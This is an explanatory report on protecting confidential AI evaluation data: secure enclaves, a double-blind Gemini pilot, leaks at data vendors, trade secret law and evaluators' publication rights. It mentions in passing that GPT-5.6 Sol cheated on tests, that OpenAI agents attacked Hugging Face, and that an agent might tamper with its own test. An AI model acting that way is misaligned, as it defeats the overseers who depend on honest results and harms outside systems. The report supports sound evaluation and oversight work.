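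In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that leading models could reproduce the original fix or other details of some problems from memory. It had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and judged that about 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because memorised answers raise scores while faulty tests lower them, even a developer that knew exactly what had leaked couldn't have used the formula to recover the true score. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but other companies were free to keep using the old test, and Meta still used it for Muse Spark that spring.

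## Protecting evaluation data during and after a test

When an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, one side usually has to expose something it wants to keep secret. If the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. The evaluator can copy the model if the developer instead shares the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Bucknall and colleagues express this mutual privacy problem with sets. If *P* is the information that a side wants to keep private and *R* is what it requires from the other, then for a developer *M* and an evaluator *E* both of these overlaps contain something:

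*P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* and *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>M</sub>*

The required information can include assurances, such as proof that nobody at the developer kept the evaluator's prompts. Even an honest developer can't easily prove this.

### Four places to run a test

How much each side exposes depends mostly on whose machine runs the model:

| Where the test runs | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see |
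|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through an API | Prompts and responses | Responses |
| Developer's premises, using the evaluator's code | Prompts and usually the test method | The results the developer releases |
| Evaluator's machines | Only what the evaluator shares | Weights and responses |
| Secure enclave | What the agreed program releases | What the agreed program releases |

An evaluator that tests a model through an API can keep its rubrics to itself by grading the responses on its own machines, but it has to trust the developer with the prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's announcement of an alternative, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that contracts and "zero logging", a promise not to store what the evaluator sends, have long kept such prompts confidential. But the project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing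 and colleagues, 2026), warns that prompts could still get into training data by accident, through as little as one forgotten debugging log.

An API also doesn't show which version of the model answered. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing else about it.

Running the evaluator's code on the developer's premises protects the developer's data better than it protects the evaluator's method. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a demonstration in which the evaluator writes code to search a model's training data for three common biological agents. The developer reviews the code, runs it and returns the results. The evaluator never handles the data, but the developer learns exactly what the evaluator is looking for. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*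 (2025) describes a similar project at the video site Dailymotion, which gave researchers mock data so they could write their code without seeing the real records.

Evaluators can easily test open-weight models on their own machines. Developers of closed models sometimes give outsiders direct access to weights for tests that have to look inside the model. But Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

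### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data the machine's operator can't read. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only encrypted data.

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the program inside sends the prompts to the developer. Before uploading anything, each side asks the enclave for a report on the software it is running. The report contains a hash of every layer, from the firmware to the test program. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. The chip signs the report with a key derived from its secret numbers, and anyone can check the signature against certificates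 that the manufacturer publishes. Each side also sends a random number that the report must include, so the operator can't reuse a report from before it changed the software.

A hash identifies the software but does not show what it does. The evaluator needs public source code to learn that, and a build process that always produces the same file from that code. The evaluator can then build the file, or ask someone it trusts to build it, and compare the hashes.

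A developer may not want anyone to read the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't read the developer's hidden code, but it knows that the code can't pass on the evaluator's prompts.

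Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps the chip's lowest-level software secret and could defeat the scheme by working with the cloud company. Enclaves have also had flaws. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, mentions past side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists other ways to check claims about a model without seeing its weights, including zero-knowledge proofs. With such a proof, a developer could show that a particular model produced a response. This would solve the problem of swapped versions, but it would not keep the evaluator's prompts private, because the developer would normally run the model itself and see them.

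### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave test with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. In place of a secret model and secret test data, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone who had to approve it on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

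On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using real confidential data. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

The MLCommons prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons keeps 12,000 private prompts per language for its official test and 12,000 public ones for practice. For the pilot, AVERI used a reserve of prompts that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

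Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed report and checks the hashes.
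4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can supply a fake model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their code and data.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

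The pilot ran on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. Enclaves on this hardware slow computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They publish neither the cost of the test nor the model's scores, and without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model did worse on prompts that Google had no chance to see.

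The pilot also didn't meet all the conditions of the general scheme. Google's engineers judged it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software.

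All of this required the evaluators to trust Google, which also owned the cloud. People who argue for enclaves usually assume that the cloud company has little reason to spy on its customers, but here the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google itself. Using another company's cloud would reduce that conflict of interest, and the 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's. But Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines and rely on the enclave to protect them.

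The pilot still protected the prompts better than an API would have. The prompts didn't pass in readable form through Google's ordinary systems, where a routine log might have recorded them. This made accidental contamination much less likely, though the evaluators couldn't completely rule out deliberate copying.

### What the evaluators could see and keep

Google saw neither the prompts nor its own model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A diagram in the technical report shows only overall scores leaving the enclave, but the text says that the evaluator, AVERI, decrypted the responses and that its staff graded them. AVERI therefore had readable copies that the enclave couldn't protect, and Trask and colleagues don't mention any rule on how long AVERI could keep them.

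The evaluator's access to the model's responses mattered little commercially in the pilot, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been public for about a year and a rival could query it directly. With a pre-release model, the same arrangement would give the evaluator responses that a rival might want to steal. With a pre-mitigation model, it would give the evaluator a collection of harmful answers, and if those leaked, the developer might not know what they contained.

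An evaluator could put the grader and the rubric inside the enclave and let only the scores out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system for private text processing on a machine with one H100, in which a small second model monitors and paraphrases. A grader model could be added similarly. MLCommons already uses a group of models to grade AILuminate responses, so this wouldn't be a big change for it.

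But an evaluator that sees only scores can't tell if the grader was wrong or the model cheated. METR, for example, could count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only because it had the transcripts. The two sides could agree to release a small random sample of responses for people to check. If the grader misjudged 10% of 400 responses, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. A leak of the sample would expose only a twentieth of the responses.

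Secrecy can also make a model harder to fix. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the developer will want to know which prompt caused it, but sharing the prompt spoils it for future tests. The evaluator could share a few failures of each kind and withhold the rest to check the fix, as Transluce's disclosure policy allows.

Even overall scores reveal a little about the hidden questions if the developer can take the test many times. It could change a few answers, see whether the score goes up and gradually work out the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a teaching chapter on evaluation, covers the Ladder algorithm, which limits this by reporting a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best score so far is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a developer whose new version gets 71% sees 70% again. The drawback is that the developer doesn't learn about small,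 real improvements.

### Large models, agents and human graders

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models are too big for that. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights. The enclaves would have to span several machines and encrypt the traffic between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary details of the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues name large clusters as their next goal, so the method is unproven for the largest models, whose developers have the most confidential information to protect.

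Agents are harder to test in an enclave because they often need to contact the outside world. UK AISI gave agents open internet access when it compared two simulated networks for hacking tests. The comparison used seven models and 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure what a capable human attacker could do with the models. Each web search from an enclave with open internet access would leak part of the test. If the agent ran on Gemini and used Google's search engine, its queries would go to the company that made the model.

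The evaluator could instead put copies of websites and tools inside the enclave. This would suit a programming task with a fixed set of files, but it would simulate an attack on a real company less realistically. Someone would also have to build and update the copies.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might also detect an agent tampering with its own test, because the software's hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the procedure they describe measures each layer of software as it loads. To detect later tampering, the enclave would have to keep measuring while the test ran. Ordinary security around the test therefore still matters. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that it had recently tightened its own security and still had work to do.

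An enclave can't hide responses from human graders, who have to read them. The evaluator could make graders work in a supervised room or through a remote screen that blocks copying. Graders could still remember what they read, and those working remotely could photograph the screen. Dividing up the work limits what any one grader can leak. If 20 graders share 400 responses equally and three grade each response, each grader sees 60.

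Evaluators who work closely with a developer also learn a lot that never passes through a test program. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily communication and frequent technical discussions with government testers at critical times. According to Anthropic, the testers' deep knowledge helped them find more complex weaknesses. That knowledge can be as sensitive as the testers' files.

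### Safeguards at data vendors

An enclave offers even less protection at vendors, where most of the known leaks began, because their contractors write and read the material all day. A vendor has to rely on limiting what each person, account or stolen password can access.

An evaluator can start by separating its projects. If each client's work has its own storage and passwords, someone who breaks into one project doesn't automatically get the others. The evaluator can also separate roles. For AILuminate, working groups wrote the definitions of hazards and the criteria for violations, while outside suppliers provided the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms. MLCommons didn't share those prompts widely with the working groups.

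A developer can also split its work between vendors to make losing everything less likely, though this doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year and would then lose everything it holds. If one vendor holds all the material, the developer has a 5% chance of losing it all that year. If four vendors each hold a quarter and breaches are independent, that chance falls to less than one in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least some material rises to 19%. Breaches may not be independent, since four vendors could all install the same compromised software, as Mercor did with LiteLLM.

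Replacing names with codes makes stolen files harder to use. A vendor could label a client's project with a random code and let only a few people see the list of codes. The developer could do the same with its model versions and never tell the vendor what the codes mean. This would have made it much harder to connect the Apple responses in the Mercor samples with Apple. Codes work less well if the prompts mention the client's products, the responses include the model's name, or a thief can compare the responses with those of a released model.

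Deleting files promptly limits how much there is to steal. A vendor that produces 10,000 graded responses a month has 240,000 after two years, but only about 20,000 if it deletes each one after 60 days. A 60-day limit would have removed at least the older of the dated rubrics in the Mercor samples. The vendor also has to make sure that backups are deleted, along with copies at other companies, such as an online spreadsheet service or the host of a grader model. Vendors may need files for longer, for instance to settle a pay dispute or check a contractor's work, so the developer could keep the long-term copy instead.

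Screenshots of contractors' work can expose the data that these measures protect. Software that takes one every five minutes captures 72 images in a six-hour shift, or 72,000 a day across a thousand contractors. A vendor that wants to check working hours could record when a contractor was active without taking screenshots. If it needs screenshots, it could turn them off whenever a client's platform is open, or delete them once it has paid for the shift. It should also treat window titles and web addresses as sensitive, since they can reveal a client's or model's name.

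A server needs to check who is requesting a file, even when the file's address is hard to guess. A program making 100 guesses a second could try every six-digit project number in under three hours, but it would never find a long random address. The Google Docs that Scale AI left open already had long random addresses, but a stranger with the link could still open them. Requiring a login and checking it against a list of people on the project would have kept that stranger out.

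The same applies to access to models. If each model had required a separate permission, and the contractor whose access was used had none for Claude Mythos Preview, that might have stopped the people who used the model without authorisation, even if they had guessed its name.

Marked copies can help trace a leak. A vendor could pick 15 places in its grading instructions and write two wordings with the same meaning for each, such as "at least two" and "two or more". That gives 32,768 combinations, enough for each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors to get a unique copy. If somebody posted the full text, the vendor could look up whose copy it was. An excerpt containing five of the 15 places would narrow the search to about 940 people.

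A leaker can remove the marks by paraphrasing, and two contractors can find them by comparing copies. The marks also identify only an account, which a hacker might have taken over. Varying a prompt or criterion could change how hard the question is or how strictly people grade it, so marks are safer in general instructions than in the test itself.

To find out which vendor leaked, a developer could use questions with invented answers. It might ask about a fictional drug and give each vendor a different "correct" dose. If a rival's model later gave one of those doses, that would point to the vendor that received it. A leak could still go undetected, because the rival might have filtered the question out or its model might not have memorised the answer. The developer would also have to keep these questions out of its own training data and scores.

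### Whether security levels cover evaluation data

Developers' public security commitments mostly cover model weights. In 2024 the think tank RAND set out five levels of security for protecting weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders, and level 5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Google DeepMind has used these levels to recommend how well to protect the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

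Some protections for model weights also help protect evaluation data on the developer's own systems. Secure laptops, careful hiring and monitoring of unusual access make both rubrics and models harder to steal. Other protections suit weights much better. RAND recommends storing weights in a few closely guarded places and letting very few people handle them, but a developer can't do this with a rubric that dozens of contractors have to discuss and apply.

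Another protection is to limit how fast data can leave a system, but this works only if the data is large. A limit that makes stealing a model's weights impractical would hardly slow the theft of a test. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose that such a limit makes it take a year to copy a terabyte, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model. Someone could still copy a million rubrics of 3 kilobytes each in about 26 hours, and 400 responses of 10 kilobytes each in about two minutes.

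A developer could meet even a high security level for its weights while a vendor kept the developer's rubrics in an online spreadsheet, because the vendor never receives the weights. Audits could also miss this. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a paper on audits by AVERI's Miles Brundage and colleagues has auditors check whether a company fails to protect sensitive data, "such as personal information or proprietary model weights". An auditor could reasonably count evaluation data as sensitive, but a developer could argue for a narrower reading that excludes it.

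Protecting evaluation data is becoming more pressing as more outsiders get access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that by September 2026 major AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. A developer could set security requirements for each kind of record and apply them to everyone who holds a copy. If a model without safety mitigations gives answers about weapons that would work, those answers would need protection close to that of the model's weights for as long as the answers remain dangerous. Scores for a model that comes out next month need strict protection only until its release.

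## Trade secrets, contracts and the public's need to know

A vendor that checks logins and separates its clients' files makes the files harder to steal. These precautions also put the clients in a better position to sue anyone who steals or buys the files, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner made a reasonable effort to keep it secret.

### Which records qualify as trade secrets

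The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by legitimate means, as long as the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Nearly every state has a similar law. The owner doesn't have to register anything, and the protection has no fixed end date. But competitors can legally discover the same thing for themselves or take a product apart to see how it works.

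A private test of 400 questions easily meets the first condition. Developers would pay to see the questions before the test, and their scores are meaningful only if they can't do so.

A single rubric is harder to protect as a trade secret. Any emergency physician could write a criterion that gives ten points for urging the patient to seek care that day, so a competitor could legitimately get it by asking one. A collection of 10,000 rubrics is more likely to qualify, since courts accept that a combination can be secret even if its parts are not. Where experiments show that a model can write rubrics that work as well as a physician's, a defendant could argue that the stolen ones were readily available. That argument would be weaker for rubrics about when to refuse, which models write badly.

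An unreleased model's responses qualify as trade secrets while nobody outside the developer can get them. Once the model is released, its ordinary answers lose most of that protection because any customer can ask the same questions, but its hidden reasoning could stay protected. Copying public answers in bulk may still be unlawful. In a dispute over life-insurance quotes, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to copy the database could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to distillation through fake accounts.

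Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled for the chemical company DuPont after photographers in a hired plane photographed its unfinished plant. The judges didn't expect DuPont to put a roof over a building site. A court would probably be similarly forgiving of a vendor that lost data through a hijacked software update, but it would be less forgiving of one that let anyone with a link read a client's manual, as Scale AI did. The client might still have a claim if its contract required confidentiality and the client had no reason to suspect that the vendor was careless.

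Copyright also protects the wording of questions and rubrics that people wrote, and unlike trade secret protection, it survives publication. The company behind the SAT used it in the 1980s against a coaching firm that had copied its questions. But copyright doesn't cover the medical knowledge in a rubric. In the US, it also doesn't cover text that a model wrote without human authorship, so protection for most leaked responses depends on trade secret law and contracts.

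### After a breach

A stolen trade secret stays protected until it becomes generally known to people who could profit from it. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because so many websites already had it. The court added that a secret can survive an obscure or brief posting.

By that standard, the few rows that Lapsus$ posted from Mercor's database have probably lost their trade secret protection, while the files it offered for sale privately may still have it. Each further sale weakens the claim. If most leading developers had a copy, the rubrics would be common knowledge in the industry even if the public had never seen them. An owner can slow the spread by asking websites to remove the files and warning likely buyers that they are stolen.

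A secret can also remain legally protected after it stops being useful. If a single developer buys the 400 questions, a court may still regard them as secret, but they are no longer a valid test of that developer's model.

### What a buyer risks

A company breaks the law if it acquires or uses a trade secret that it knows, or has reason to know, was obtained improperly. An AI developer that bought Mercor's files after the news coverage in spring 2026 could hardly claim not to know that they had been obtained improperly. A company that received the files without knowing this would become liable if it found out and kept using them.

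The damages might not deter a large developer. If a rival uses 10,000 stolen expert comparisons that took 3,300 hours at $150 an hour, it saves about $500,000. For deliberate theft, a court can award up to twice that amount on top of the original damages, for a total of about $1.5 million. Whether a court would award this much depends on where the case is heard, because appeals courts disagree about when saved costs count as damages.

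An order to stop using the material could cost the rival much more. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained personal data, and the owner of stolen rubrics could ask a court for something similar. If the rival had used the rubrics in a long training run, it might have to repeat the run.

But the owner would first have to show that the rival had used the rubrics. This may be harder than showing the use of stolen responses, because a model trained on responses may repeat their phrases, while one trained with rubrics was not trained on their text. The best evidence would be in the rival's training records, but the owner needs a plausible complaint before it can demand them. Suing a foreign buyer is harder still. US law applies to conduct abroad if some act that furthered the theft took place in the US, but a judgment is of little use against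 a company with no assets there.

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive uses nearly the same definition. It also lets owners act against "infringing goods" that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, though it isn't clear that a model offered over the internet is a "good". The directive makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The US law gives narrower immunity to people who report a suspected violation of the law in confidence to the government or a lawyer. That immunity wouldn't cover someone who gave a newspaper a document like Meta's chatbot rules.

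### Two lawsuits

Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling, in a San Francisco federal court in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), the complaint accuses Ling of copying more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Gizmodo reports that Scale wants damages, the return of the documents and an order barring Mercor from using them.

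According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Mercor had never accessed the drive and had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale answered that this would destroy key evidence. A company that finds a competitor's rubrics on a new employee's laptop could also destroy evidence by deleting them, so it is safer if it locks the files away and calls a lawyer.

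The documents in the suit were apparently about winning and keeping customers, so the case may have little bearing on rubrics or test items. Mercor could cite the open Google Docs as evidence that Scale was careless with secrets, although a court would look at how Scale protected the files in the suit.

xAI sued OpenAI that same month, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI had accused former employees of taking files but hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them or used what they took. A developer that suspected a rival of buying its rubrics could fail in the same way, since a suspicious improvement in the rival's model wouldn't by itself show that the rival had bought them.

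### Who controls what evaluators publish

Contracts can protect information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, but they bind only the people who sign them. Data vendors' contracts mostly require silence. Outside evaluators also have to keep secrets, but they want to tell the public what they found.

When METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review covered only confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

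Other METR projects had different terms. For its Frontier Risk Report, the participating companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. In August METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and could access more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except where they marked an exclusion.

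In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time.

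The Reuters report relies on two anonymous sources, but the companies' replies, relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), partly support it. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it removed secret details but didn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

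Removing trade secrets from a report can also remove findings. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model began to cheat on tests after a change in its training. The developer regards the change as a trade secret and cuts it from the report. Readers learn that the model cheats but not why, so they can't judge whether the next model will cheat too. Reuters' sources say this kind of overlap between secrets and findings causes arguments and redactions.

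The agreements announced since then handle it in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will get employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic won't publish everything itself, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't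 publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". The right is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

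The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set common terms with a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers matters such as access, and requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write the standard, says it tests pre-release models that are as close as possible to the versions customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It has also published reports independently of the developers, for example on GPT-5.5.

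The AEF-1 standard can't override a contract. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to meet the standard, but the policy allows for binding non-disclosure agreements that prevent Transluce from following it. An evaluator that dislikes a developer's terms can refuse the work, but the developer can then choose another evaluator, or none if the law doesn't require one.

### What developers have to disclose

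California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require some disclosure. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories whose models are capable enough to pose systemic risks |
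| Public gets | Large developers' safety frameworks; for each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Government also gets | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents |
| Developer may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

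Neither requires a developer to publish its test questions, rubrics or responses. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a test of ordinary medical advice, like the warfarin question, falls outside that definition.

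According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the EU code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

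Signatories must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that has its vendors delete files early would therefore have to keep a copy itself.

### The undisclosed US framework

As well as keeping test questions secret, the US government has refused to publish a framework for testing the security of frontier models. The White House drew it up in 2026 and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do such work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

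Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's institute, which raised fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models. If so, the framework's secrecy would matter more.

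Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government responded with 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all of the substance redacted and learned little beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy's lawyer said the group would keep pursuing the framework in court.

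The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies haven't had to show that disclosure would cause them substantial harm. This exemption could cover many of the results developers give the government, but it fits rules that officials wrote themselves poorly. Other exemptions, such as those for internal deliberations and classified information, might fit better.

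There are good reasons to keep parts of a security test secret. If a developer knew the exact score at which officials would object to a release, it could train its model to stay just below it. But the government could hide the questions and cut-offs and still publish which models it tests, what dangers it looks for, who decides and how a company can object. Publishing the framework would settle whether it is voluntary, as Gold describes it, or a way of deciding which models can be released, as Marcus describes it. Companies that have read the framework can also prepare for it, which puts the others at a disadvantage for no security reason.

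### The case for and against private tests

A private test is harder to train for. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten old problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the old ones.

An evaluator can also publish the subjects it tests but hide how much each counts. Truong and colleagues discuss a model of this by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer. Suppose a developer can add ten points of improvement, divided as it likes between accuracy and safety. If it knows that accuracy counts for 80% of the score, it does best by putting everything into accuracy, which raises its score by 8 points. If the evaluator instead secretly tosses a coin between 80/20 and 20/80, the same choice gains either 8 points or 2. Splitting the effort equally gains 5 points either way. Both choices gain 5 points on average, so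 a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort. Leaking the result of the coin toss would remove the reason to work on both.

These models assume that developers are trying to game the test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that telling developers what matters can help if they are trying to improve.

The main objection to private tests is that only the owner and the people it gives access to can find the mistakes in them. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests in about 81 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Those problems were public, so researchers anywhere could have found the faults.

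Private tests can also hide conflicts of interest. Bansal and Maini, in a 2025 paper on private evaluators, warn about companies that both sell training data and rank models, as Scale AI does with its SEAL leaderboards. Scale's training data may resemble its test questions even if no question appears in both, which would favour its customers. The same annotators may also write the training data and judge the test responses, so that a customer's model learns its graders' preferences. Mercor is in a similar position with its own benchmarks. These incentives don't show that either company favoured a client.

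Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. They take the SAT as their example. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes what they are meant to measure, how it builds the test and how well scores predict university grades. For an AI test of medical advice, the equivalent of that last item would be evidence that models with higher scores give patients better advice in practice. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence.

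Their proposal is least clear about rubrics. They list scoring criteria as part of the public design but the rules and thresholds for judging an answer as private content, and a rubric contains both. An evaluator could publish that its rubric rewards urgent referrals and penalises unsafe changes to medication, but keep the specific criteria for the warfarin question private because they give away the answer.

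### Would more openness help a rival?

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, shows how much developers could disclose about even hazardous tests. It covers tests of chemical and biological risk in model reports (also called system cards), which developers publish with new models. Developers following it would report details such as what the test measures, how it was scored, which version of the model was tested, how people performed on it and what the results mean. They would include a sample question rather than the whole test.

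For an invented test of 400 questions, a reader who wanted to misuse such a report would get roughly this:

| Published detail | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and why | Broad subjects to train for | Dangers the developer tests for |
| How experts wrote and checked the questions | Help in building a similar test | Almost none |
| Model version, tools and number of attempts | Some testing methods | Whether safeguards were on |
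| Scores, error ranges and human results | The model's rough strength | Whether the model is worth attacking |
| One harmless sample question | The format | Almost none |

A rival couldn't use this information to compare the two models question by question, train on expert criteria or distil the responses. If the rival's model memorised the sample question, its score on the whole test would rise by at most a quarter of a point. The report is also published when the model is released, and anyone can then measure the model's strength directly. The report would have to include little of what made the Mercor samples sensitive, such as responses from Apple's models or successive versions of a rubric.

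Two of these details could still be valuable. A developer may have found an unusual way to get the best performance out of its model, and a full description would reveal it. The developer could instead describe the method in general terms and show the rest to an evaluator. The list of subjects also lets developers train for the test, as students do for the SAT. This matters most if the test samples only a few narrow tasks.

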